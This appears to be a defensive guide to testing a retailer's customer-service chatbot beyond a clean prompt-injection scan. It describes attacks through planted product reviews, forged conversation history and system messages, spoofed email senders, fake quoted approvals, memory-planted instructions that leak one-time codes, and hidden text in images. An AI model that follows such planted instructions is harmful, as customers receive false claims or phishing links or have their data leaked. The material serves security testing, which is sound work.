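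It is less clear why these attacks work so well. Gong and colleagues suspect that models reject requests that visibly depart from the task, but a model may sometimes treat a sentence in the document as a fact rather than an instruction. The customer gets a false answer in both cases, but the two explanations would call for different remedies. Training a model to ignore embedded instructions might not make it less likely to accept false claims in its sources.

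Agents with tools had the same weakness. On AgentDojo, injections that asked for a slightly wrong action succeeded in 7.5–32.4% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 1.5–5.9% for the benchmark's own attacks. The comparison is rough because Gong and colleagues counted their attacks as successful when the agent made the wrong call, while the benchmark checks what happened afterwards. Many of the wrong actions were also fairly mild. In one banking task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50, and the attacker tries to change the amount to 51 or move the date by a day. The benchmark's own attack on the same task tries to change the user's password.

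A small change can still be serious if the attacker picks the right detail. Suppose a planted review makes the retailer's chatbot falsely tell customers that the kettle switches itself off when it boils dry. The reply contains no marker, link or refund promise, and the model calls no tool. None of the retailer's five success conditions covers a false statement about a product, so the evaluator would score every successful attempt as a failure.

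## Which weaknesses does a prompt scanner leave untested?

The retailer could add a success condition for false statements about products and run the scan again, but the scan would still miss faults in parts of the application it never reaches, such as the code that stores the conversation or a mailbox that receives customers' emails.

### What garak covers

When Derczynski and colleagues introduced garak in 2024, they wrote that nobody can know every vulnerability of even one language model, so a scan cannot give a complete answer about its security and should support a human assessment. All the probes were in English. garak measured how easily someone could get a model to behave in certain ways. Developers would need other security tools to find problems in the wider system, such as code execution or insufficient access controls.

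Later versions of garak cover more. The agent_breaker probe attacks a chatbot's tools, and in the newer GOAT probe, an attacking model tries to jailbreak the target over several turns. *Translation Support* describes a feature that translates the prompts and the keywords that detectors search for. *visual jailbreak* describes an image probe, but it tests for jailbreaks and runs only if the developer selects it.

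These additions still work through the conversation. When garak gets its list of tools from the chatbot, it doesn't test any tool the chatbot leaves out. The example settings in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* include probes named web_injection and exploitation. A detector that reads replies can show that the model wrote dangerous text, but not whether a browser or server would run it, because that depends on the rest of the application.

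Some scanners do test access controls. Giskard's *Excessive Agency (OWASP LLM 06)* describes a probe for broken object-level authorisation, the fault in the retailer's original lookup function. The probe sends requests for other people's records, either in ordinary language or through tool calls with altered record numbers. It could have found the retailer's fault only if the model had called the function. If a more resistant model had refused the supposed technician every time, the scan would have been clean, and only a direct call to the function would have revealed the fault.

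### Chatbots that accept a forged conversation

Eight of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied accepted a forged conversation history, a fault that no typed message can reveal. To choose the plugins, they searched the WordPress marketplace for chatbots and got 116 results. They excluded, among others, plugins with fewer than 50 installations, plugins they could not run, and plugins that owners could not customise with their site's content. To the remaining seven, they added ten commercial plugins that work on any website.

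Each plugin leaves a recognisable marker in a page's HTML. The researchers found the 10,417 sites by searching for these markers in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that covered 38.3 million registered domains in August 2024. They then installed each plugin on a test site and examined the traffic between the browser and the server.

About 8,000 sites, roughly three-quarters of the list, used the eight faulty plugins. One plugin accounted for about half of those sites, so the total reflects the popularity of a few products more than how carefully plugin makers work in general. The total also includes sites where the chatbot no longer worked. Automated checks of three popular plugins with this fault found that 53% to 96% of the chatbots worked, depending on the plugin.

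*Wild Chatbots*, an earlier poster by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues from the same group, reported the fault in 8 of 20 plugins, on more than 1,500 sites. The full paper's figures differ and are better to use, because the poster covered a smaller set of websites, only 3,094 of which had a chatbot plugin.

Typing attacks into the chat box cannot reveal the fault. Suppose the retailer had used one of these plugins. Each time the customer presses "send", a script on the page adds the new message to the conversation stored in the browser and sends everything to the server. A tester who types an attack controls only the new message, and the script fills in the rest accurately. A server that checks the history would therefore receive the same requests as one that does not, and treat them the same way, however many attacks the tester types.

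A scanner connected directly to the server can also miss the fault, because its connector usually puts each attack in the new message field and leaves the history empty or fills it with the real conversation.

The tester has to change the history instead. On the staging copy, they can alter a harmless detail in one of the chatbot's earlier replies, resend an ordinary request, and look at the assembled text in the log. If the altered reply is there, the server accepts forged history. The tester should also add a harmless message labelled as a system message, because seven of the eight plugins accepted those as well. Neither result depends on how the model responds to the forged text.

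The most direct fix is to store the conversation on the server or with the model provider. Kaya and colleagues also suggest signing each message with a secret that only the server holds, so it can reject any message it did not issue. The signature would need to cover the message's role and its place in the conversation, or a visitor could rearrange genuine messages.

The researchers told the makers of all eight plugins about the fault in October 2024. The maker of the most popular one moved the history to its server by December. Another said some of its features relied on modifying messages, and added only a warning in the log. The study reports no fix for the other seven plugins, which were on about 5,700 sites in April 2025. These plugins' administration pages did not originally show forged messages, so a site's owner who read the chat logs would have found no sign of an attack.

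### Email, one-time codes and phone lines

Many customer-service chatbots also send emails, verify customers and answer messages from a support inbox. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, looked for flaws in these functions and presented the results at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that the work earned more than $50,000 in bounties (payments for reporting flaws) over a few weekends, without automated scanners.

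The bounties suggest that companies accepted the flaws as real. But the article doesn't give the number of chatbots De Ceukelaire tested, so it can't show how common the flaws are. It also doesn't compare his results with a scanner's, and Intigriti has a commercial interest in human testing. The location of the flaws is a stronger argument that scanners leave some untested, because many involved email headers, phone lines or limits on guessing a code, which a scanner doesn't reach through the chat box.

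Some flaws were in the feature that emails customers a transcript, which an attacker could use to send someone else a phishing message from the company's own support address. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say most security teams would not treat this as urgent by itself. It becomes more serious when the chatbot also accepts replies by email, because the chatbot then has to work out who sent them.

Several chatbots did not identify an email's sender reliably. Some relied on the "From" address, which anyone can forge. With others, the mail system authenticated one address in the message, but the chatbot looked up the account for a different one. The message passed the check, and the attacker received the victim's data. Even a properly authenticated email may not express what its sender wants. An out-of-office reply comes from the victim's mailbox, but it can repeat a subject line written by the attacker,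 and the chatbot may treat that line as a request.

In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) advises companies to list every action their chatbot can take and to require a second check, ideally by a person, before it moves money, data or access. He adds that a chatbot with no injection problem can still be misused if the code that carries out its actions doesn't verify who is asking. For example, if the retailer let customers continue a chat by replying to the emailed transcript, the safest response to any request about an order would be a link to the website, where the customer has to log in before the code does anything.

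One-time codes also had flaws. One chatbot limited wrong guesses but counted them separately for each way of writing an email address, so an attacker could get three more guesses at the same code by writing the address differently. A company's phone line may also keep its own count or ask easier questions. In one case, the attacker took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a US social security number. The fix is to count failures by account across all channels and issue a new code once someone reaches the limit. To test this, the developer can enter wrong codes for one test account through each channel in turn and confirm that the limit applies to the total.

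Human approval did not always help, because the reviewer could see an email's formatted text while the chatbot read a plain-text part with different contents. In another case, an attacker typed a fake approval into an email as if quoting an earlier reply from the company. The support software displayed it as a genuine message from staff, and the chatbot went ahead with a $4,200 refund. Trusting the quoted reply is much the same mistake as accepting a conversation history from the browser. The application should take earlier messages from its own records and show reviewers exactly the text that the model received.

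### Other gaps and the tests that find them

The retailer's scan also left out six areas that a developer can check with ordinary tests. Most of these tests need only a harmless marker and the logs from the staging copy.

| Untested part | Ordinary test | Sign of a fault or of something else to scan |
|---|---|---|
| Other content sources | Put a different marker in each source, using the form an outsider would use, and ask questions that should retrieve it | A marker reaches the assembled text from a source that the scan left out |
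| Memory between sessions | Give the chatbot a harmless instruction in one chat, then open a new chat without resetting the account | The instruction is in the new chat's assembled text |
| Data shared between users | Have two test customers ask the same questions, both in turn and at the same time | One customer's marker appears in the other's chat |
| Other languages | Translate at least one attack for each goal into several languages | The attack meets its success condition in any of them |
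| Images and files | Upload pictures and documents with markers in visible text, hidden text and file details | Hidden text reaches the model, or a file replaces a trusted record |
| Third-party components | Record all browser traffic during an ordinary chat, and run a conventional web security scanner | The traffic contains the system prompt, an access key or unneeded tool results, or the scanner finds a known flaw |

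The scan covered the chat box and the reviews but not the delivery notes or the manufacturers' product descriptions. Kaya and colleagues mention further sources of text on other websites, such as contact forms, social media feeds, guest posts and support threads. They found that 15 of the 17 plugins copied visitors' text from web pages along with the owner's. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a forum comment that advertised a nonexistent discount code. After the chatbot's crawler collected the page, the chatbot cited the comment as if it were company policy.

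A developer may not know every place where visitors can write on a large site. Kaya and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to find the parts of a page that contain visitors' text, so that the developer can keep them out of the knowledge base. In a small test on 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right areas with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page. Because the tool reads web pages, it would not find delivery notes, which are in the order database.

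Tests can easily miss attacks that rely on memory, because resetting the test account between attempts erases any instruction that would have lasted into the next chat. In one attack Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe, an email contained an instruction for how a support agent should handle the next message from a certain sender. The agent retained the instruction, and when a genuine one-time code arrived later, it passed the code to the attacker. If the retailer adds a memory feature, the developer should test whether a retained instruction can trigger a tool call and whether deleting a memory really removes it.

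Data can pass from one customer to another without any attack. If the retailer saves answers and reuses them for identical questions, a customer who asks where their parcel is could get the answer meant for someone else. A scan that runs one attempt at a time and looks only for successful injections would probably miss this. Kaya and colleagues found live chatbots that revealed email addresses and past conversations with customers, although they did not measure how often this happened.

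An attacker can also exploit weak separation between customers. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe support systems with predictable case numbers, where one email could plant an instruction in many customers' cases at once. Random case numbers make this harder, but the system should also check that the sender belongs to the case. The developer can test that check by sending a harmless message from one test customer to another's case.

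The chatbot sites in the plugin study used 93 languages, but 81% of the sites were in English, Spanish, German, French or Portuguese. Kaya and colleagues cite research in which models were more likely to comply with malicious requests in languages with little training data. An English-language shop should test other languages too, because an attacker can use any language the model handles.

Translating a scan introduces errors. garak still relies on English rules to find where sentences begin and end, and many of its detectors use classifiers trained on English. They may therefore misclassify a reply and miss a successful attack. Conditions based on tool calls avoid this problem, since an email to an outside address is the same in any language. For conditions that depend on the reply, someone who speaks the language should check a sample of both the attacks and the verdicts.

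Images need testing if the retailer lets customers upload photographs of damaged goods. In July, the security company Praetorian (2026) announced 13 image probes for its own scanner, including nearly invisible text, instructions in a picture's metadata, and pictures that exploit the way software resizes them. Whether a resizing attack works can depend on the retailer's upload code, so these tests should include the upload form, not just the model. If the chatbot opens pictures from web addresses, the sender's server can send a harmless picture to a member of staff and a different one to the chatbot. The application can prevent this by downloading the picture once and using that copy for both.

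An uploaded file can do harm even if the model never treats its text as an instruction. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire report a chatbot that built a file's location from the customer's offer number. An attacker uploaded a file and supplied a false offer number that pointed to it, so the chatbot read the attacker's file as the company's offer. Conventional security testers routinely look for this kind of fault and can find it without involving a model. The fix is to accept only offer numbers in the expected format and look them up in the database.

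The browser may be the most revealing place to check third-party components. Kaya and colleagues found that four plugins exposed the site owner's system prompt there in plain text. Another plugin, used on more than 130 sites, exposed the owner's OpenAI access key, which anyone could have used to run up charges. The most popular plugin also sent the browser the raw results of tool calls before the model had processed them. An evaluator that reads only the chatbot's reply would miss all of this, but a developer can find it during an ordinary conversation with any major browser's built-in tools.

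The developer should also compare the version of each component with public lists of known vulnerabilities. The two most popular WordPress plugins in the study each had more than ten entries on these lists, for faults such as SQL injection. Both also accepted a forged conversation history, a fault that had gone unnoticed and unreported for nearly two years. A plugin with no known vulnerabilities therefore still needs the history test.

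## What should a developer do after a clean scan?

The amount of further testing a chatbot needs depends mainly on the harm an injection could still do. If the chatbot only answers from pages that staff write, an attacker can get little more than a false or embarrassing answer in their own chat. A chatbot that reads order records and sends email can harm other people, so it needs further tests, some of them run by people who did not build it.

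| What the chatbot can do | Reasonable further testing |
|---|---|
| Answer from public pages that only staff can edit | An afternoon of attacks by hand, a check of how the chat window displays links and images, and a new scan after changes |
| Also read reviews or other text from outsiders | Adaptive attacks through each source of that text |
| Also read private records | Direct tests of every function, attacks by a tester who knows the defences, and an outside penetration test before launch |
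| Also send messages, change orders or pay refunds | An outside test that includes email, phone lines and staff approval, then close monitoring and perhaps a bug bounty |

The retailer's chatbot belongs in the last row because of its email function.

### Informed testers and adaptive programs

The easiest next step is to ask a colleague who didn't build the chatbot to spend a few days attacking the staging copy. The colleague should have the system prompt, the list of tools, the filter settings and the logs. A real attacker would have to work these out by trial and error, but may have months to do it.

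The logs also give the tester a starting point. In the retailer's final scan, the functions blocked tool calls in five attempts, so the tester already has prompts that control the model. The tester can work on getting past the functions, or on goals that no function blocks, such as getting the chatbot to falsely promise a refund.

A program that revises its own attacks can try far more variations at low computing cost. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes one such program, PIMiner, and puts the cost of preparing it at about $20 in model charges, excluding a subscription that covers the expensive attacking model. Training an attacker with reinforcement learning against a model such as GPT-5 can cost over $100, and the trained attacker often works poorly on other models.

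*AutoPI* (2026) compares how much computing time several programs use against a small open-weight model. AutoPI itself used about 0.6 seconds of one graphics processor's time per attempt, AutoDojo 2.9 and PIMiner 14, so a thousand attempts would take between ten minutes and four hours. AutoPI's designers made the comparison, so its lead needs independent confirmation, but even four hours of processor time costs little compared with a tester's wages. Most of the developer's work is in the connector and the success conditions, which the retailer already has.

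Nasr and colleagues consider both human and automated attackers important. They warn against a simple comparison of the two, because the cost of an attempt differs too much between them.

### Outside penetration tests

In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to try to break into its system. One supplier's rate card for the UK government's marketplace, *G Cloud 14* (2026), lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day, or £8,000 for five days, and conventional testing at £1,200 a day. Software Secured, a Canadian firm, advertises AI tests from $10,800. Somniac Security charges £900 to £1,500 a day for AI security consultancy, which may not include any attacks.

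These are sellers' asking prices, and they don't show how many flaws a test of a given length will find. Quarkslab's leak on attempt 131 shows that a professional test can find something after a long run of failures, but one case isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

The contract should cover the whole web application. Kroll, a consultancy that sells such tests, assesses language models only as part of a web application test. Testers can then look for faults outside the model, such as a server that accepts a forged conversation history. The retailer should also ask for a record of the failed attacks and reserve a day for retesting the fixes.

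### Bug bounties and safe harbour

A bug bounty encourages outsiders to keep searching for flaws after the hired testers have left. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google had paid over $430,000 for reports about its AI products by October 2025. A shop can't match Google's rewards, but it can copy some of the rules that large programmes use.

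OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of third-party prompt injection if the attack hijacks a victim's agent so that it takes a harmful action or leaks information, and works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks from the programme. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that Google has a similar exclusion because a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session.

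The exclusion would suit the retailer, but the 50% rule would not. The kettle review worked in only three of ten replays, so the rule would have rejected an attack that sent a customer's transcript to a stranger. For serious leaks, a better rule would accept any success that the staging logs confirm.

Researchers also need to know that the retailer will not sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* describes testers who fear breaching terms of service and losing their accounts. The US Justice Department announced four years ago that it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research, CyberScoop reports. That policy binds only prosecutors, so a company could still sue.

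HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes, offers its customers standard safe-harbour terms for AI research. A company that adopts them authorises good-faith testing, promises not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. The terms cover only systems that the company owns or controls, so the retailer could authorise attacks on its own chatbot, but not on the model provider's servers or the plugin maker's.

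If a developer offers a bug bounty, someone has to read all the reports. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* describes how a flood of AI-generated reports led the Internet Bug Bounty, an international programme, to pause submissions. A small retailer might do better to publish a security contact address with safe-harbour terms, then invite a few researchers to test a staging copy of the chatbot that uses invented customers.

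### Which changes call for a new test

A test result applies to the combination of parts that the developer tested, so a change to any of them can make it stale.

| Change | What the old result no longer covers | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | How the model responds to any of the attacks | The full scan, harmless requests and adaptive attacks |
| System prompt | The same, even if the new wording looks safer | The full scan and harmless requests |
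| New tool or wider permissions | Harm that was impossible before | Direct tests of the function, and attacks with new success conditions |
| New document source | Text from the people who can write to it | Planted text, sent through the real route |
| Filter or threshold | Which attacks and which customers it blocks | The full scan and harmless requests |
| Scanner or evaluator | Comparisons with earlier success rates | The new evaluator on the saved replies |

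*AI Assurance* (2026) treats changing the model and prompt at the same time as the riskiest kind of change, and recommends testing each change separately before testing the combination. The retailer would first run the new model with the old prompt, so that a rise in successful attacks has only one possible cause.

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh one. For the fixed set, it suggests a simple measure of how much the system's behaviour has changed:

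D = probability that the old and new versions give different outcomes to the same request

An outcome is a category, such as answering, refusing or calling a tool. Suppose the retailer runs its 60 attacks and 40 harmless requests once on each version, and eight of the 100 outcomes differ, so the estimate of D is 8%. Replies vary by chance, so the developer should also run the same requests twice on the old version. If those two runs differ on seven requests, the 8% is weak evidence that the update changed anything.

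A change can be an improvement, so D only identifies the replies worth reading. It also misses changes within a category, such as a correct answer about refunds becoming a false promise, because both replies are classed as "answered".

Whenever the code or prompt changes, the retailer could run the direct function tests, both regression attacks, and a small fixed set of attacks and harmless requests. It could run the full scan weekly and before any change listed in the table goes live. Every three months it could test with newly collected attacks and an adaptive program, and it could arrange an outside test every year or after a redesign.

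### Model updates that nobody announced

The weekly scan is necessary even if the retailer changes nothing, because the provider may change the model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine have dated or versioned model names, but only five document a name that customers can use to stay on one fixed snapshot. Many also offer aliases, names that point to whichever version the provider currently recommends, but only two publish a central list of the snapshots behind them. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

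The developer should use a pinned model name where one exists. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that developers block a model update until it passes their own tests, which is possible only if the provider lets them choose when to switch. Providers retire old snapshots, so the developer should plan to run the next comparison before the retirement date.

Even when a developer pins the model version, the provider can still change its filters, hidden instructions or request routing. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider verify that the system in service is the one it evaluated. The same model can also behave differently on another host. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds a default content filter that OpenAI's own service does not have, so a retailer that moves between them should repeat the scan.

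A developer can sometimes detect a change in a model cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model endpoints every hour for over four months. They requested one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from hour to hour, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only large jumps. At GPT-4.1's prices, such a check costs about 14 cents a year.

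They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, run by seven providers. All but three affected open-weight models, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, although one replied that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs the probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway returned. A jump would give the retailer a reason to run the full scan that day. If its provider doesn't return the probabilities, the retailer could send a small set of attacks and harmless requests each day instead, though this is a cruder check.

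### Monitoring the live chatbot

The live logs need to record much the same information as the staging logs, plus the time, the customer's identity and a session number that links the records of one chat. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from CoSAI, an industry coalition, also lists token use, since a sudden rise can indicate abuse. The live logs contain real customers' messages, so the retailer has to restrict access to them and decide in advance how long to keep them.

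Failed tool calls are especially useful. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed calls can reveal one at an early stage. OWASP AI Exchange suggests rules that sort events into those that need no action, an automatic response or a human investigation. For the retailer, the rules might be:

| Event in the live log | Possible innocent cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
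| The lookup function rejects one order number | A typing mistake | Keep the record |
| It rejects three different order numbers in one chat | A customer with several accounts | Block further lookups in that chat |
| The model gives the email function an outside address | A customer wants a copy sent to work | Ignore the address and have someone read the chat |
| Unusual tool calls in several chats follow the same review | Probably none | Remove the review from the search and alert someone immediately |

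An injection that only changes an answer leaves no unusual tool call, so the retailer can look for false answers by reading a random sample of chats each week and giving customers a button to report a wrong one. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends logging changes to models, prompts and safeguards. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells investigators to check whether anyone has altered the guardrails or the logging.

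Rate limits slow an attacker who needs many tries. If each visitor can send 20 messages a day, 500 attempts take 25 days instead of an afternoon, which gives staff time to notice. An attacker with many accounts or internet addresses can get around the limit. The limit also does nothing against an injection planted in a review, since the messages that trigger it come from honest customers.

### Switching off a tool and handling an incident

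Every tool needs an off switch that works without the model, by making the function itself reject all calls. Removing the tool's description from the prompt is not enough, because the model could still request the tool in a chat that is already under way. The developer can test the switch on the staging copy with a scripted call, and should prepare a message that directs customers to their account page while the tool is off.

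The plan for incidents should name the person who can use the switch, including at weekends. Suppose an alert shows that a review has been putting phishing links into customers' chats. The retailer could respond as follows:

1. Switch off email and stop the search from retrieving reviews. Neither step destroys evidence.
2. Copy the review, the logs and the current settings before anyone deletes or repairs anything. CoSAI stresses keeping the raw replies, because the model may not produce the same output again.
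3. Search the logs for every chat that retrieved the review, to find the affected customers.
4. Ask a lawyer whether the retailer must notify the customers or a regulator. Data protection laws such as the GDPR set strict deadlines.
5. Delete the review from the site, the search index and any cache, then fix the weakness that let it work.
6. Replay the attack and the harmless requests before restoring the functions one at a time.

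CoSAI recommends reviewing an incident within one to two weeks of resolving it and running a practice exercise every quarter. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) may be a better starting point for a retailer's security staff, since it does not require deep knowledge of generative AI.

### A truthful test statement

Customers, managers or business partners may ask the retailer whether its chatbot is safe. Using the invented results of the scans, it could answer:

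> On 5 October 2026 we tested version 2.4 of our support chatbot on a staging copy with invented customers. The chatbot used a model snapshot from August 2026 and the same system prompt, tools and filter as our website. We ran 60 fixed attacks, adapted from a public collection, five times each, making 300 attempts. We entered 36 of the attacks in the chat box and planted 24 in product reviews. Software checked for a leaked system prompt, another customer's order, email to an outside address and phishing links, and a language model checked for false refund promises. These checks reported no successful attacks, but we have not yet read the replies by hand. In five attempts, the model followed the attack and requested a forbidden action, which our application blocked. An earlier scan found two attacks that worked, and we have fixed both problems. In that scan the chatbot also made one false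 refund promise that the automatic check missed. We have not fixed that problem. We did not test adaptive attacks, long conversations, forged conversation history, delivery notes, manufacturers' product descriptions, memory between chats, separation between customers, other languages, uploaded files, third-party components or false statements about products.

The retailer's evidence contradicts the claim that its chatbot is "secure against prompt injection", because the model followed the attacker in five attempts and an attack that produces false refund promises may still work. The claim would also cover every attack, every route into the chatbot and every harmful result indefinitely, while the retailer tested only one version, using 60 fixed attacks and two routes, and checked for five harmful results.

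Companies call plenty of software "secure" even though it has flaws, but with SQL injection they can at least point to parameterised queries as a reason why the whole class of attack should fail. The retailer has no such reason for its model, and David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.
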